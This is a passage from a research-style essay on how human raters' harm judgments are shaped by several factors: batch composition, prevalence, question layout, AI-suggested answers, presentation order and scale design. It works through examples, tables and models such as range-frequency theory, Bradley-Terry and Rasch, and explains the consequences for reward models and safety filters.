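- severe batch: 0, 25, 50, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100

Severity runs from 0 to 100 in both batches, so a response with a severity of 50 has an R of 0.5 in each. But that response is worse than eight of the other ten responses in the mild batch and only two in the severe batch.

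| Response | Batch | R | F | J | Rating (1 + 4J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 50 | Mild | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 3.6 |
| Severity 50 | Severe | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| Severity 75 | Mild | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.825 | 4.3 |
| Severity 75 | Severe | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 3.5 |

The same response gets a 3.6 when rated alongside mild responses and a 2.4 alongside severe ones. If w were 0, only rank would matter, and the ratings would depend on the rest of the batch as much as they would if each batch were fully ranked on its own. With w at 0.5, this dependence is half as large.

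Parducci lists ten comparisons from published experiments, on subjects from the size of squares to the sweetness of lemonade. In all ten, people gave an item near the middle of the range a higher rating when low items were more common. The difference ran from 0.11 to 0.42 of the scale, with a median of about 0.2, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. In one experiment, two groups each won an average of 14 cents per turn. One group's winnings ran from 1 to 21 cents and were mostly high, and its average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 7. The other's ran from 7 to 27 cents and were mostly low, and its average satisfaction was 3.4. The theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5. A safety team that tracks the average harm rating of its batches could similarly be misled by a change in that rating when the average harm has not changed.

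### What a reward model learns from uneven batches

Suppose a developer collects household requests in the mild batch and medical requests in the severe one. A regression reward model can recognise the topic from the text, so it can fit both sets of ratings. It learns to give a household response with a severity of 50 a score of 3.6 and a medical response with a severity of 75 a score of 3.5, so the less severe response gets the higher score. A filter that blocks everything above 3 stops the household response but lets through an equally harmful medical response, which scores 2.4.

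When two batches have the same end points, the error is (1 − w) times the difference in F, which here is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the scale. Hiring more raters doesn't reduce this error if they all see the same batches. Correcting each rater's slope and offset doesn't help either when every rater works on both batches, because the error comes from the batch rather than the rater. Shuffling all the requests into new random batches for each rater does help, because each response is then rated alongside the same mix of other responses on average.

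Shuffling still leaves the distances distorted. Suppose 95 percent of responses have a severity below 10 and the rest are spread up to 100. A response with a severity of 10 has an R of 0.1 and an F of 0.95, so J is 0.525 and the rating is 3.1. Severities from 0 to 10 therefore take up 2.1 points of the scale, while those from 10 to 100 take up 1.9. The order is right, so a threshold can still separate mild responses from severe ones. But a language model trained on these scores would gain slightly more from removing a trivial fault than from turning a catastrophic response into a mildly bad one.

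### When harmful responses become rare

Participants in Parducci's experiments rarely had a fixed meaning to judge by. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the same kind of drift even with a yes-or-no question such as "Is this unethical?" They asked people to act as members of an ethics board and accept or reject 240 research proposals, which ranged from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants. Those participants became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while people who saw a constant mix did not change.

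In a simpler version, participants decided whether dots were blue. When blue dots became rare, they started to call purple dots blue. This happened even when Levari and colleagues warned participants that blue dots would become less common, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. Written guidelines are therefore unlikely to prevent this shift. If a language model becomes safer between rounds of data collection, raters may label milder faults unsafe, and the share of unsafe responses will appear to fall less than it has.

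Studies of medical images complicate the prediction. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When disease was rare and the volunteers got feedback on their answers, they became less ready to report it. Without feedback they became, if anything, slightly more ready to report it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also states that low prevalence can bias people in either direction. Safety raters might therefore miss rare dangers if they get immediate corrections, and flag too much if they don't. Keeping the share of harmful responses constant from round to round would avoid having to guess which bias applies.

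### The order and layout of the questions

Ratings depend on the previous few items as well as the overall mix. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found that raters' judgments changed with the order in which they saw the items. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one person scoring texts for subjectivity noticed giving lower scores after a run of highly subjective texts. This is one person's impression, but the shift is in the direction that range-frequency theory predicts.

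Shuffling removes useful context as well as unwanted context. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compared ratings of the same spoken sentences presented in random order and in their original sequence. Raters heard the emotions as more positive in sequence. They may have understood the speaker better that way, so random order isn't necessarily fairer. Chatbot developers can shuffle whole conversations but should keep the turns within each one in order.

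The layout of the questions can also act as an anchor. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 crowdworkers judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts and collected three judgments of each of the 3,000 tweets in every layout. The table shows the percentage of judgments that found each kind of language.

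| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

Workers who judged every tweet for hate speech before answering a second question labeled a quarter more tweets as hate speech than workers who saw both questions on one screen. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, workers found hate speech in 46.6 percent of tweets when that question came first and 39.3 percent when it came second. The single screen needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout. Raters may likewise miss some harms when a safety form lists a dozen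 kinds on one screen.

They then trained BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each layout. The models' hate speech predictions agreed with one another fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.75 and 0.84. Their accuracy, averaged over hateful and other tweets, ranged only from 68.1 to 70.4 percent, and models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. A different group of workers used each layout, and no layout was repeated with a second group, so some of the disagreement between models would have appeared even if the layouts had been identical. The layout clearly changed how often people said yes, but it had only a modest effect on the trained models.

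Even asking raters about themselves can change their ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people completed a step that drew on their lived experience before they judged harm, and 44 did not. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it. The difference was larger among people without relevant experience (0.40) than among those with it (0.28). The step may have biased the ratings upwards or helped people notice harms they would otherwise have overlooked, and the averages fit either explanation.

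### Answers filled in beforehand

An obvious way to save money is to have a language model suggest an answer and a person check it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this approach on excerpts from community conversations about Covid and vaccines. Crowdworkers chose which of 20 themes applied to each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw themes that GPT-4 suggested, either as a list or already highlighted on the form. Five people judged each excerpt.

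A majority of the five workers independently chose 40 percent of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 81 to 87 percent with them. All five chose 8 percent of the themes unaided and 38 percent when the form highlighted them. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19. The suggestions didn't save time, although workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about their quality.

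The high agreement came partly from everyone seeing the same suggestion, so it is weaker evidence of good data than usual. The suggestions also distorted the evaluation of GPT-4, whose average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels but 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. If a developer pre-filled severity ratings with an existing reward model's scores, a new model trained on those ratings could learn the old one's mistakes and still appear accurate when tested on labels collected the same way.

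Suggestions can still help when they are good. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), groups with suggestions were more accurate as well as more consistent. The danger is greatest when the suggestion is wrong and the rater can't easily tell. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures, and workers caught 82 percent of those with wrong digits but only 31 percent of those they could catch only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. A wrong safety rating for a drug dose would be more like the second kind of error.

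Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. They were 68 percent accurate and the others were 66 percent accurate, but the difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for age, attitudes and other factors. In safety rating, the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. If "safe" takes one click and "unsafe" requires a category and an explanation, raters will probably mark fewer responses unsafe.

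Beck and colleagues also varied the first three suggestions, which were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. Neither this nor a bonus for accuracy made a difference to later answers. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Every worker saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how far a suggestion moves an answer. The unaided group in the study by Schroeder and colleagues provides that comparison.

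### What reaches comparisons

Asking raters to compare two responses avoids much of the batch effect. In range-frequency theory, a more severe response always gets a higher J than a less severe one in the same batch, so the rater picks the right one whatever else is in the batch. Graded comparisons, in which raters also say how much better one response is, are less protected from the effect. The ratings of the responses with severities of 50 and 75 differ by 0.7 points in the mild batch and 1.1 points in the severe one. If raters judge gaps the way they rate single responses, they might call the same difference "slightly better" in one batch and "better" in the other. There is some evidence that context affects perceived gaps. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that people judged the similarity of colours differently when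 90 percent of the colours came from one category.

Comparisons have an accidental anchor of their own in the order of the responses. A simple way to represent it is

chance of choosing the second response = σ( r(second) − r(first) + b )

where b is the advantage of coming second. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. If the responses were equally good on average, b would be roughly ln(41.6/36.5) = 0.13. A response that is better by 1 would then win 76 percent of the time in second place and 70 percent in first. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger language models may have written more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness ratings also favoured the second response, by 39.3 percent to 33.9 percent, which fits that explanation.

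Randomising the order nearly cancels a bias of this size. If one language model always supplies the second response, however, the reward model isn't given the position and will learn b as a reward for whatever distinguishes the language model's writing, such as its length. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, offer a correction for data already collected. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model accounts for features such as screen position and produced more accurate rankings than earlier models on real crowdsourced data.

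Longer lists may be more vulnerable to order effects than pairs. In 2009 the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange began to show answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), users were up to 30 percent more likely to choose an older answer when it was listed first than when the order was random. The preference for the top answer grew with the number of answers on the page, which is a reason to shuffle the items within each set in best-worst scaling too.

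Some influences would change the choice itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that hours of stressful work could alter what raters prefer. Suppose a rested rater puts a measured reply 1 point above an effusively comforting one, and an exhausted rater puts it 1 point below. If a fifth of the answers come from exhausted raters, the measured reply wins 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 64 percent of the time, and the best-fitting gap is 0.57. Collecting more data under the same working conditions would only make that estimate of 0.57 more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

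*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that on ambiguous or value-laden questions, people may have no settled preference and construct one when asked. The paper accepts that if someone chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference. But a dataset that records the choice in only one context can't show how often the person would choose A in others.

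### Examples on the scale

Deliberate anchors can remove part of the batch effect. If every rater sees the same example at each end of the scale, as in PluriHarms, R no longer depends on the most and least harmful responses in the batch, but F still depends on the batch. Both batches in the table had the same end points, and the ratings still differed by 1.2 points.

The choice of example also moves the whole scale. Take a response with a severity of 50 and an F of 0.5. If the example of a 5 is a mass poisoning with a severity of 100, R is 0.5 and the rating is 3. If the example of a 5 has a severity of 60 instead, and nothing in the batch is worse, R is 0.83 and the rating is 3.7. Neither scale is wrong, but a developer who changes the example halfway through a collection would mix ratings from two different scales.

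Examples at every level should help more, since they limit F's influence. They don't guarantee that people use the scale the same way, though. The specialists had reference paintings on their screens and still used it differently.

### Rating the same described cases

Anchoring vignettes instead let raters use the scale as they like. Everyone rates the same few described cases, and the researcher places each rater's other answers relative to those ratings. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues set out the method in 2004 for surveys that compare people in different countries.

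Of the two raters from the previous section, Ana gave a 62 to a response with a severity of 80, and Ben gave a 65 to one with a severity of 65. Now both also rate two vignettes, with severities of 25 and 75.

| Rater | Milder vignette | Worse vignette | Response | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 60 | 62 | Above both |
| Ben | 25 | 75 | 65 | Between them |

The positions put the two responses in the right order. Unlike slope and offset corrections, the method doesn't assume a linear relationship between severity and rating. But it gives only positions, and all responses above the worse vignette get the same one, so separating a dangerous dose from a mass poisoning would require another vignette between them. If a rater gives both vignettes the same number, the method can't separate responses that fall between the two.

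It also depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that a rater uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for everything else. The drift that Levari and colleagues found makes this doubtful over a long session. A rater who scores the vignettes first and then reads 200 mild responses may be much stricter by the end. Mixing the vignettes into each batch would help. Under range-frequency theory, a vignette with a severity of 60 would be rated between the responses with severities of 50 and 75 in both the mild and the severe batch, even though the change of batch moved the ratings themselves by more than a point.

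The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same severity in a vignette. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) used vignettes to control for how people use a 0-to-10 scale. It told participants to judge each life from the character's point of view, not by their own values. That instruction is harder to adapt to ratings of harm, because a rater's values are often part of what the developer wants to measure. And if a pharmacist noticed a drug interaction in a vignette that other raters missed, the method would adjust for the higher rating as if it were a habit of scale use, as standardising does.

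None of the preference datasets described so far used vignettes, but the shared prompts in PluriHarms could serve that purpose. Schroeder and colleagues gave each worker two test questions from a small set that nearly everyone had answered the same way in a trial. A safety team that uses similar questions to catch careless raters could choose ones at several levels of severity and also use the answers as vignette ratings, at almost no extra cost.

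## Whether raters can report degrees of harm

Anchors and corrections for scale use help only if raters' numbers reflect how harmful a response is. This is hard to check because nobody can measure a response's true severity. Researchers who study crime have faced the same problem since the 1920s, and have dealt with it mainly by asking people to judge the same offences in different ways and comparing the results.

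### The seriousness of crimes

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone applied his law of comparative judgment to 19 offences. He gave 266 students all 171 possible pairs and told them to underline the more serious offence in each, guessing if necessary. He then used the law to convert the size of each majority into a distance between the two offences on a scale of seriousness.

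Thurstone checked the finished scale by using it to predict the students' choices. Forgery stood at 1.562 with a dispersion of 0.613, and seduction, then a crime, at 2.273 with a dispersion of 0.438. The distance between them, in standard deviations, was 0.711/√(0.613² + 0.438²) = 0.94. At that distance, 83 percent of students should call seduction worse, and 82 percent did. A few predictions were wrong by 8 or 9 points. He had fitted the scale to these same choices, so some of the agreement was inevitable, but 19 positions and 19 dispersions couldn't reproduce 171 percentages this well unless the answers were fairly consistent.

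The method has trouble when people are unanimous, because a unanimous choice implies an infinite distance between the two items. In *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons* (Trynes, 1993), 78 students and soldiers in New Zealand compared ten crimes, from murder to cannabis possession. Everyone or nearly everyone made the same choice on many pairs, so Trynes had to use a version of the method designed for incomplete data.

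In 1964 the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang used a method called magnitude estimation to ask raters how much more serious one offence was than another. The researcher gives one offence a number, such as 10 for stealing a bicycle. A rater who thinks another offence is 20 times as serious gives it 200, and one who thinks it half as serious gives it 5. According to Normandeau (1966), in *Measurement of Delinquency in Montreal*, nearly 800 police officers, students and juvenile court judges rated 141 events for Sellin and Wolfgang. The groups agreed closely on both the numbers and the order of seriousness.

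Normandeau repeated the last stage of their work with 232 French Canadian students. The table compares some of the averages with those from Philadelphia.

| Offence | Philadelphia | Montreal |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of $5 | 22.1 | 3.2 |
| Theft of $5,000 | 69.1 | 44.0 |
| Armed robbery of $5 | 86.3 | 35.3 |
| Rape | 186.3 | 139.0 |

Raters in the two cities put these offences in nearly the same order, although those in Philadelphia ranked the armed robbery above the $5,000 theft and those in Montreal ranked it below. They disagreed much more about the ratios. Rape was rated about 8 times as serious as a $5 theft in Philadelphia and 44 times in Montreal. The students in Montreal may have seen larger differences between the offences, or they may have used a wider range of numbers, and the averages can't show which. A later Canadian study of 2,738 raters, *Towards the Measurement of Criminality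 in Canada* (Akman, Normandeau and colleagues, 1968), concluded that the ratios converge as more groups take part. The ratios from one class of students may therefore be unreliable.

Kern and Bales (1980), in *Measuring the Severity of Self-Reported Delinquency*, had one group of criminology students rate 20 juvenile offences from 1 to 11 and another group judge them by magnitude estimation, with 81 usable answer sheets from each. The two methods put the offences in nearly the same order but produced very different distances in severity between them.

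| Offence | Average rating, 1 to 11 | Magnitude estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping school | 2.19 | 1.4 |
| Running away from home | 3.42 | 2.5 |
| Armed robbery | 9.78 | 75.5 |
| Rape | 10.56 | 195.9 |
| Murder | 10.95 | 412.1 |

On the rating scale, the step from armed robbery to murder (1.17 points) is slightly smaller than the step from skipping school to running away (1.23). In magnitude estimation, raters judged murder more than five times as serious as armed robbery, but running away less than twice as serious as skipping school. The rating scale had no room for such a difference because it stopped at 11, and murder's average of 10.95 means that nearly everyone gave it an 11. A regression reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score the two steps as about equal.

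The magnitude estimates aren't necessarily right either. Trynes reviews several objections, including that people find it hard to think of one crime as a multiple or fraction of another, and that the method has no true zero. A crime rated twice as high may therefore not be twice as serious. Group averages can also agree closely even when individuals within each group disagree widely.

In *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988), the same 80 students judged crimes by forced choice and by graded ratios, and the two sets of results correlated very highly. Differences between people are therefore less likely to explain the disagreements about distance. But two scales can correlate highly even when one is badly distorted at the top, where a safety team most needs the distances to be right.

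### Testing a rater without a true severity

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, replaces true severity with a label that marks each item as a violation or not. The label can come from trained raters who follow written guidelines, or from the crowd, excluding the rater or group being tested. For crowd labels, the researchers first count every score of 1 or more as a violation, then repeat the test with cut-offs of 2, 3 and 4 and average the results.

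A rater who responds to severity should meet two conditions. As the rater's score rises, a larger share of the items with that score should be violations. Violations should also get higher scores than other items. Mishra and colleagues measure the first with monotonic precision area. If p(s) is the share of items scored s that are violations, then for each score above 0 they calculate

Y(s) = sum, for i from 0 to s − 1, of [ p(s) − highest p among scores 0 to i ]

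On a scale from 0 to 4, the largest possible total is 6, so

monotonic precision area = ( Y(1) + Y(2) + Y(3) + Y(4) ) / 6

A negative result counts as zero. The second measure, weighted recall area, is

sum over all scores s of ( share of non-violations scored below s ) × ( share of violations scored s )

This equals the chance that a random violation gets a higher score than a random non-violation, with ties counting as failures.

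Suppose two raters, Cara and Dan, score the same 20 responses, of which 10 are violations.

| Score | Cara: safe | Cara: violations | Cara: p | Dan: safe | Dan: violations | Dan: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

For a score of 4, Cara's Y is (1 − 0) + (1 − 0.25) + (1 − 0.67) + (1 − 0.75) = 2.33. Her four values are 0.25, 1.08, 1.33 and 2.33, which add up to 5, so her monotonic precision area is 5/6 = 0.83. Dan's are 1, 0.33, 0 and 1, which give 2.33/6 = 0.39. Their weighted recall areas are

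Cara: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.88

Dan: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.88

Dan separates violations from safe responses as well as Cara does, but a 2 or a 3 from Dan is a weaker sign of a violation than a 1. A developer could safely set a threshold just above 0 on Dan's scale but would learn little from how far a score exceeds it. The area under the ROC curve, a standard statistic that counts a tie as half a success, is nearly the same for both raters, at 0.92 for Cara and 0.90 for Dan.

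Because the label is binary, neither measure tests whether raters order the violations correctly by severity. A rater who gives every safe response a 0 and grades the violations perfectly from 1 to 4 gets a monotonic precision area of 4/6 = 0.67, and would still get 0.67 if they gave the worst violations a 1 and the mildest a 4. A rater who scored safe responses 0 or 1 and gave violations a 2, 3 or 4 at random would get a perfect area of 1. The measure therefore gives higher scores to raters who put the line between safe and unsafe near the middle of the scale, even if they can't grade severity beyond it.

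References with several standards reduce this problem. With the crowd's scores, the cut-off of 4 separates the worst items from the merely bad ones. Five experts labelled each image in the main dataset, and if some are stricter than others, a mild violation will get fewer "unsafe" labels than a serious one. But on average about four of the five agreed, and when all five label an image "unsafe", their labels can't show whether it is unpleasant or appalling.

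### Groups that separate harm but grade it differently

The images came from DIVE, a dataset built on 1,000 prompts and described in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). Its crowd raters came from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and scored each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The table shows Mishra and colleagues' results for five ethnic groups, measured against the experts' labels. Each group's score for an image is its members' most common answer.

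| Raters | Sexual: monotonic precision | Sexual: weighted recall | Violent: monotonic precision | Violent: weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

On sexual images, East Asian raters separated violations from other images slightly better than any other group, but their scores rose less steadily with the experts' labels than those of three other groups. Across all images, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision but matched the others on weighted recall. The share of violations didn't rise consistently as East Asian raters' scores went from 1 to 3.

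No group was consistently worse at grading harm. Latinx raters came last on sexual images but second on violent ones, and they and Black raters responded most to the severity of biased images. The ranking also depended on the reference. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the experts' labels with the rest of the crowd's scores, groups of Black raters had the lowest results on both measures. The researchers suggest that the experts' guidelines covered harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd missed. If so, these groups' low results reflect a fault in the crowd's scores rather than in their own grading.

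Similar differences appeared in a dataset of 107,620 online comments that people had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. Groups for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision against the rest of the crowd, and groups aged 18 to 24 had the best combined results. Earlier work on these comments suggested that young people may be most familiar with the slang. Monotonic precision can be lower because raters lack this kind of knowledge or because they hold a different opinion, as when a religious rater finds blasphemy more toxic than most people do.

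Mishra and colleagues warn that their measures are "not designed as a means to exclude any groups" with low scores. They recommend examining the items behind a low score and keeping any items that reflect a distinct view of safety in the reward model's training data. But they also suggest choosing the most responsive raters within every group. This would keep each group in the data but could remove its dissenters, because they also score poorly against the reference. The study trained no reward models, so it can't show whether choosing raters this way would improve one.

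### Ten questions instead of one number

Another way to measure degrees of harm is to ask several questions about different levels of harm. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) asked raters ten questions about each social media comment. These ranged from mild ones about disrespect and insult to severe ones about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. A comment that merely insults a group should get a yes only to the milder questions, so the pattern of answers indicates how hateful the comment is.

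They combined the answers with the many-facet Rasch model, which examiners use to correct for strict marking. For a yes-or-no question, it becomes

log( chance of yes / chance of no ) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − rater's bar

A difficult question gets a yes only for very hateful comments, and a rater with a high bar rarely says yes. Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1, the question about insults has a difficulty of −1, and the one about genocide has a difficulty of 3. A rater with a bar of 0 says yes to the insult question with probability σ(2), or 88 percent, and to the genocide question with probability 12 percent. For a rater with a bar of 1, the figures are 73 and 5 percent. Under the model, these two raters should disagree fairly often, and both sets of answers can still help place the comment.

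Raters have to judge some of the same comments before anyone can estimate each rater's threshold. Kennedy and colleagues had 11,143 crowdworkers judge 50,070 comments. Each worker saw 26 comments, including six from a shared reference set, and at least four people judged every comment. They also spread each worker's comments across the expected range of hatefulness, so nobody saw only mild or only severe ones. The final scores had a reliability of 94 percent, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness.

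A language model could learn these levels from the text. When it predicted the answers to the ten questions and converted them into a score, the result had a correlation of 0.843 with the measured scores, compared with 0.839 when it predicted the score directly. The ten answers added little accuracy, but they help explain a comment's score by showing a moderator, for example, whether a high score came from insults or from a call for violence.

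Most of the questions originally offered five answers, but raters couldn't use all five consistently. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports that the scale worked better with four answers for insult, three for humiliation and two for dehumanisation, violence and genocide, because some of the thresholds between neighbouring answers had been out of order.

Suppose a question offers "no", "partly" and "yes", and a comment is at the level where "no" and "yes" are equally likely. If the threshold for "partly" is −1 and the threshold for "yes" is 1, the model gives "partly" a 58 percent chance. If the thresholds are reversed, "partly" has a 16 percent chance and the other two have 42 percent each. The most likely answer then changes directly from "no" to "yes" as comments get worse.

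On the gravest questions, then, people's yes-or-no answers were more useful than their five-way grading. Few comments support genocide, even in a sample chosen to include violent ones, so the middle answers may also have been too rare to measure well. Most of the information about severity came from asking a series of questions. A safety team could similarly ask whether a response could cause harm, whether the harm could be permanent, and whether it could kill someone.

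Sachdeva and Boudol also had nine language models answer the ten questions. Scores built from their answers put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scores did (correlation 0.916), but the gravest questions were much further apart. The models' answers about violence agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha 0.758) even though the thresholds for that question were out of order, so agreement alone can't show that a scale's levels work.

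A drawback of the Rasch model for safety is that it gives each rater only one threshold. A rater who is strict about religious insults and lenient about sexist ones gets a threshold in between, and the model treats the remaining difference as error. Mishra and colleagues object to such models for this reason. The Rasch model also assumes that harm varies along a single dimension, which is easier to defend for hate speech than for a set of responses that includes fraud, overdoses and insults.

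### What the scores leave out

Some raters explain their scores when they get the chance. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues analysed 5,372 comments from people who scored 1,000 generated images, apparently the same images as in DIVE. The 637 raters scored, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. They consistently gave higher scores for harm to others. If a form asks only "How harmful is this?", each rater has to decide whether to answer for themselves or for others.

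The comments also describe different concerns that a harm score combines into one number. Raters complained about distorted faces, poor image quality and pictures that didn't match the prompt. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, many of them about images the raters hadn't marked as harmful. One rater found a picture of red paint frightening because "most would assume blood". A 2 for that picture could mean that it is mildly harmful, or that it is harmless to people who recognise the paint and very upsetting to those who don't. A reward model trained on scores alone would treat that 2 the same as a 2 for a picture that everyone finds slightly unpleasant.

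Raters left comments on only 16.8 percent of their ratings. A third of the raters wrote none, and 90 people commented on more than 20 images each, so the comments overrepresent a minority who commented often. *Just a Strange Pic* also uses GPT-4o to count moral themes, including purity, a theme related to disgust. In a test on Reddit posts, GPT-4o identified only 20 percent of the posts that trained raters had marked for purity, so the counts are less reliable than the comments. Still, a short comment box for raters' reasons would help a developer tell a serious danger that a rater was unsure about from a minor one that the rater was sure of.

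### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have had the same raters judge the same harmful responses by ratings, comparisons and best-worst choices, and then trained a reward model on each set of answers. Among the closest studies, Borg matched the people and the crimes across formats but trained no models. HelpSteer2-Preference matched the raters and responses and trained reward models on both formats, but excluded unsafe content. Poletto and colleagues collected three kinds of judgment of hate in tweets, but the number of tweets labeled hateful differed so much between formats that the resulting classifiers were hard to compare.

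The experiment could work without a measure of true severity, as long as the responses were written so that their order of severity was known in advance. In a second study, Trynes wrote a more and a less serious version of each of ten crimes by changing the injury or the amount of money involved, and people's choices moved the crimes along the scale as expected. A safety team could similarly write versions of response C that exceed the safe dose by a little, by a lot and by a fatal amount, then test whether each reward model's scores fall as the dose rises, including among responses that are all unsafe.

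Dose alone wouldn't show how much more harmful one response is than another, since doubling the overdose doesn't necessarily double the harm. To estimate that difference, the researchers could ask toxicologists how likely each version is to cause lasting injury. They would also need to vary which format each rater used first, because comparing two doses may change how someone later rates them. Each format should get the same amount of paid time rather than the same number of answers, since a best-worst set takes much longer to judge than a single response.

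## What each design does to borderline cases

Suppose 100 people rate the harmfulness of a response from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 counts as harmful. If 48 raters give it an 80 and 52 give it a 20, the mean is 48.8 and the majority label is "not harmful". Response B, the advice to take one more tablet, might divide people like this if some pictured a user who had already taken a full dose and others didn't. If all 100 people give another response a 49, it gets the same label and nearly the same mean, but nobody thinks it seriously harmful.

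### What remains of a divided response

| What the developer keeps | Divided response | Middling response |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Not harmful | Not harmful |
| Mean | 48.8 | 49 |
| Soft label (share of raters who call it harmful) | 0.48 | 0 |
| Only responses on which raters mostly agree | Nothing | Not harmful |
| Full distribution | 48 at 80, 52 at 20 | 100 at 49 |

A filter based on majority labels lets both responses through. If the 48 raters who called the divided response harmful noticed a danger that the others overlooked, the filter has missed a harm. The label could also change with a smaller sample. If the developer randomly hires only five raters from the full group, there is a 46 percent chance that most of them will call the divided response harmful.

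A regression reward model trained with squared error learns the mean, a score that no rater gave. A developer who lowers the filter's threshold to 45 to catch divided responses will also block the middling response, perhaps needlessly. Training with absolute error instead gives the median, which is 20 but would become 80 if three raters changed sides.

Soft labels distinguish the two responses. A developer could block anything that more than 40 percent of raters call harmful, which would block the divided response and allow the middling one. But a soft label records only which side of the line each rater chose. If 48 raters had given a 51 and 52 had given a 49, the soft label would also be 0.48, even though the raters almost agree.

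Developers often discard items that divide raters. HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, dropped pairs on which raters' answers differed widely or cancelled out. If the remaining responses all had severities below 30 or above 70, a classifier could set its threshold anywhere between 30 and 70 and fit the labels equally well, so the data wouldn't show whether it refuses too much or too little.

With the full distribution of ratings, a developer can choose a rule that suits the level of danger, such as blocking any response that a quarter of raters scored 70 or above. This requires many raters per response, but many preference datasets contain only one judgment per pair.

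Comparisons lose the division among raters in a different way. If everyone rates one response 30 and another 70, the divided response beats each of them in 52 percent of comparisons, because 52 of the 100 raters think it safer than both. To match those results, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score it 0.08 units above each, which would give the other two the same score. But every rater agrees that those two are far apart, so no set of scores can fit all three results.

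In best-worst scaling, the divided response's score depends heavily on the other responses in the set. If everyone rates the others 10, 30 and 70, 48 percent of raters pick the divided response as the most harmful and nobody picks it as the least harmful, so it scores 0.48. If a response rated 90 replaces the one rated 10, 52 percent pick the divided response as the least harmful and it scores −0.52.

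### Training on the split

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets, covering logical inference, politeness and pictures of animals and objects. For a yes-or-no question, the loss with soft labels is

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

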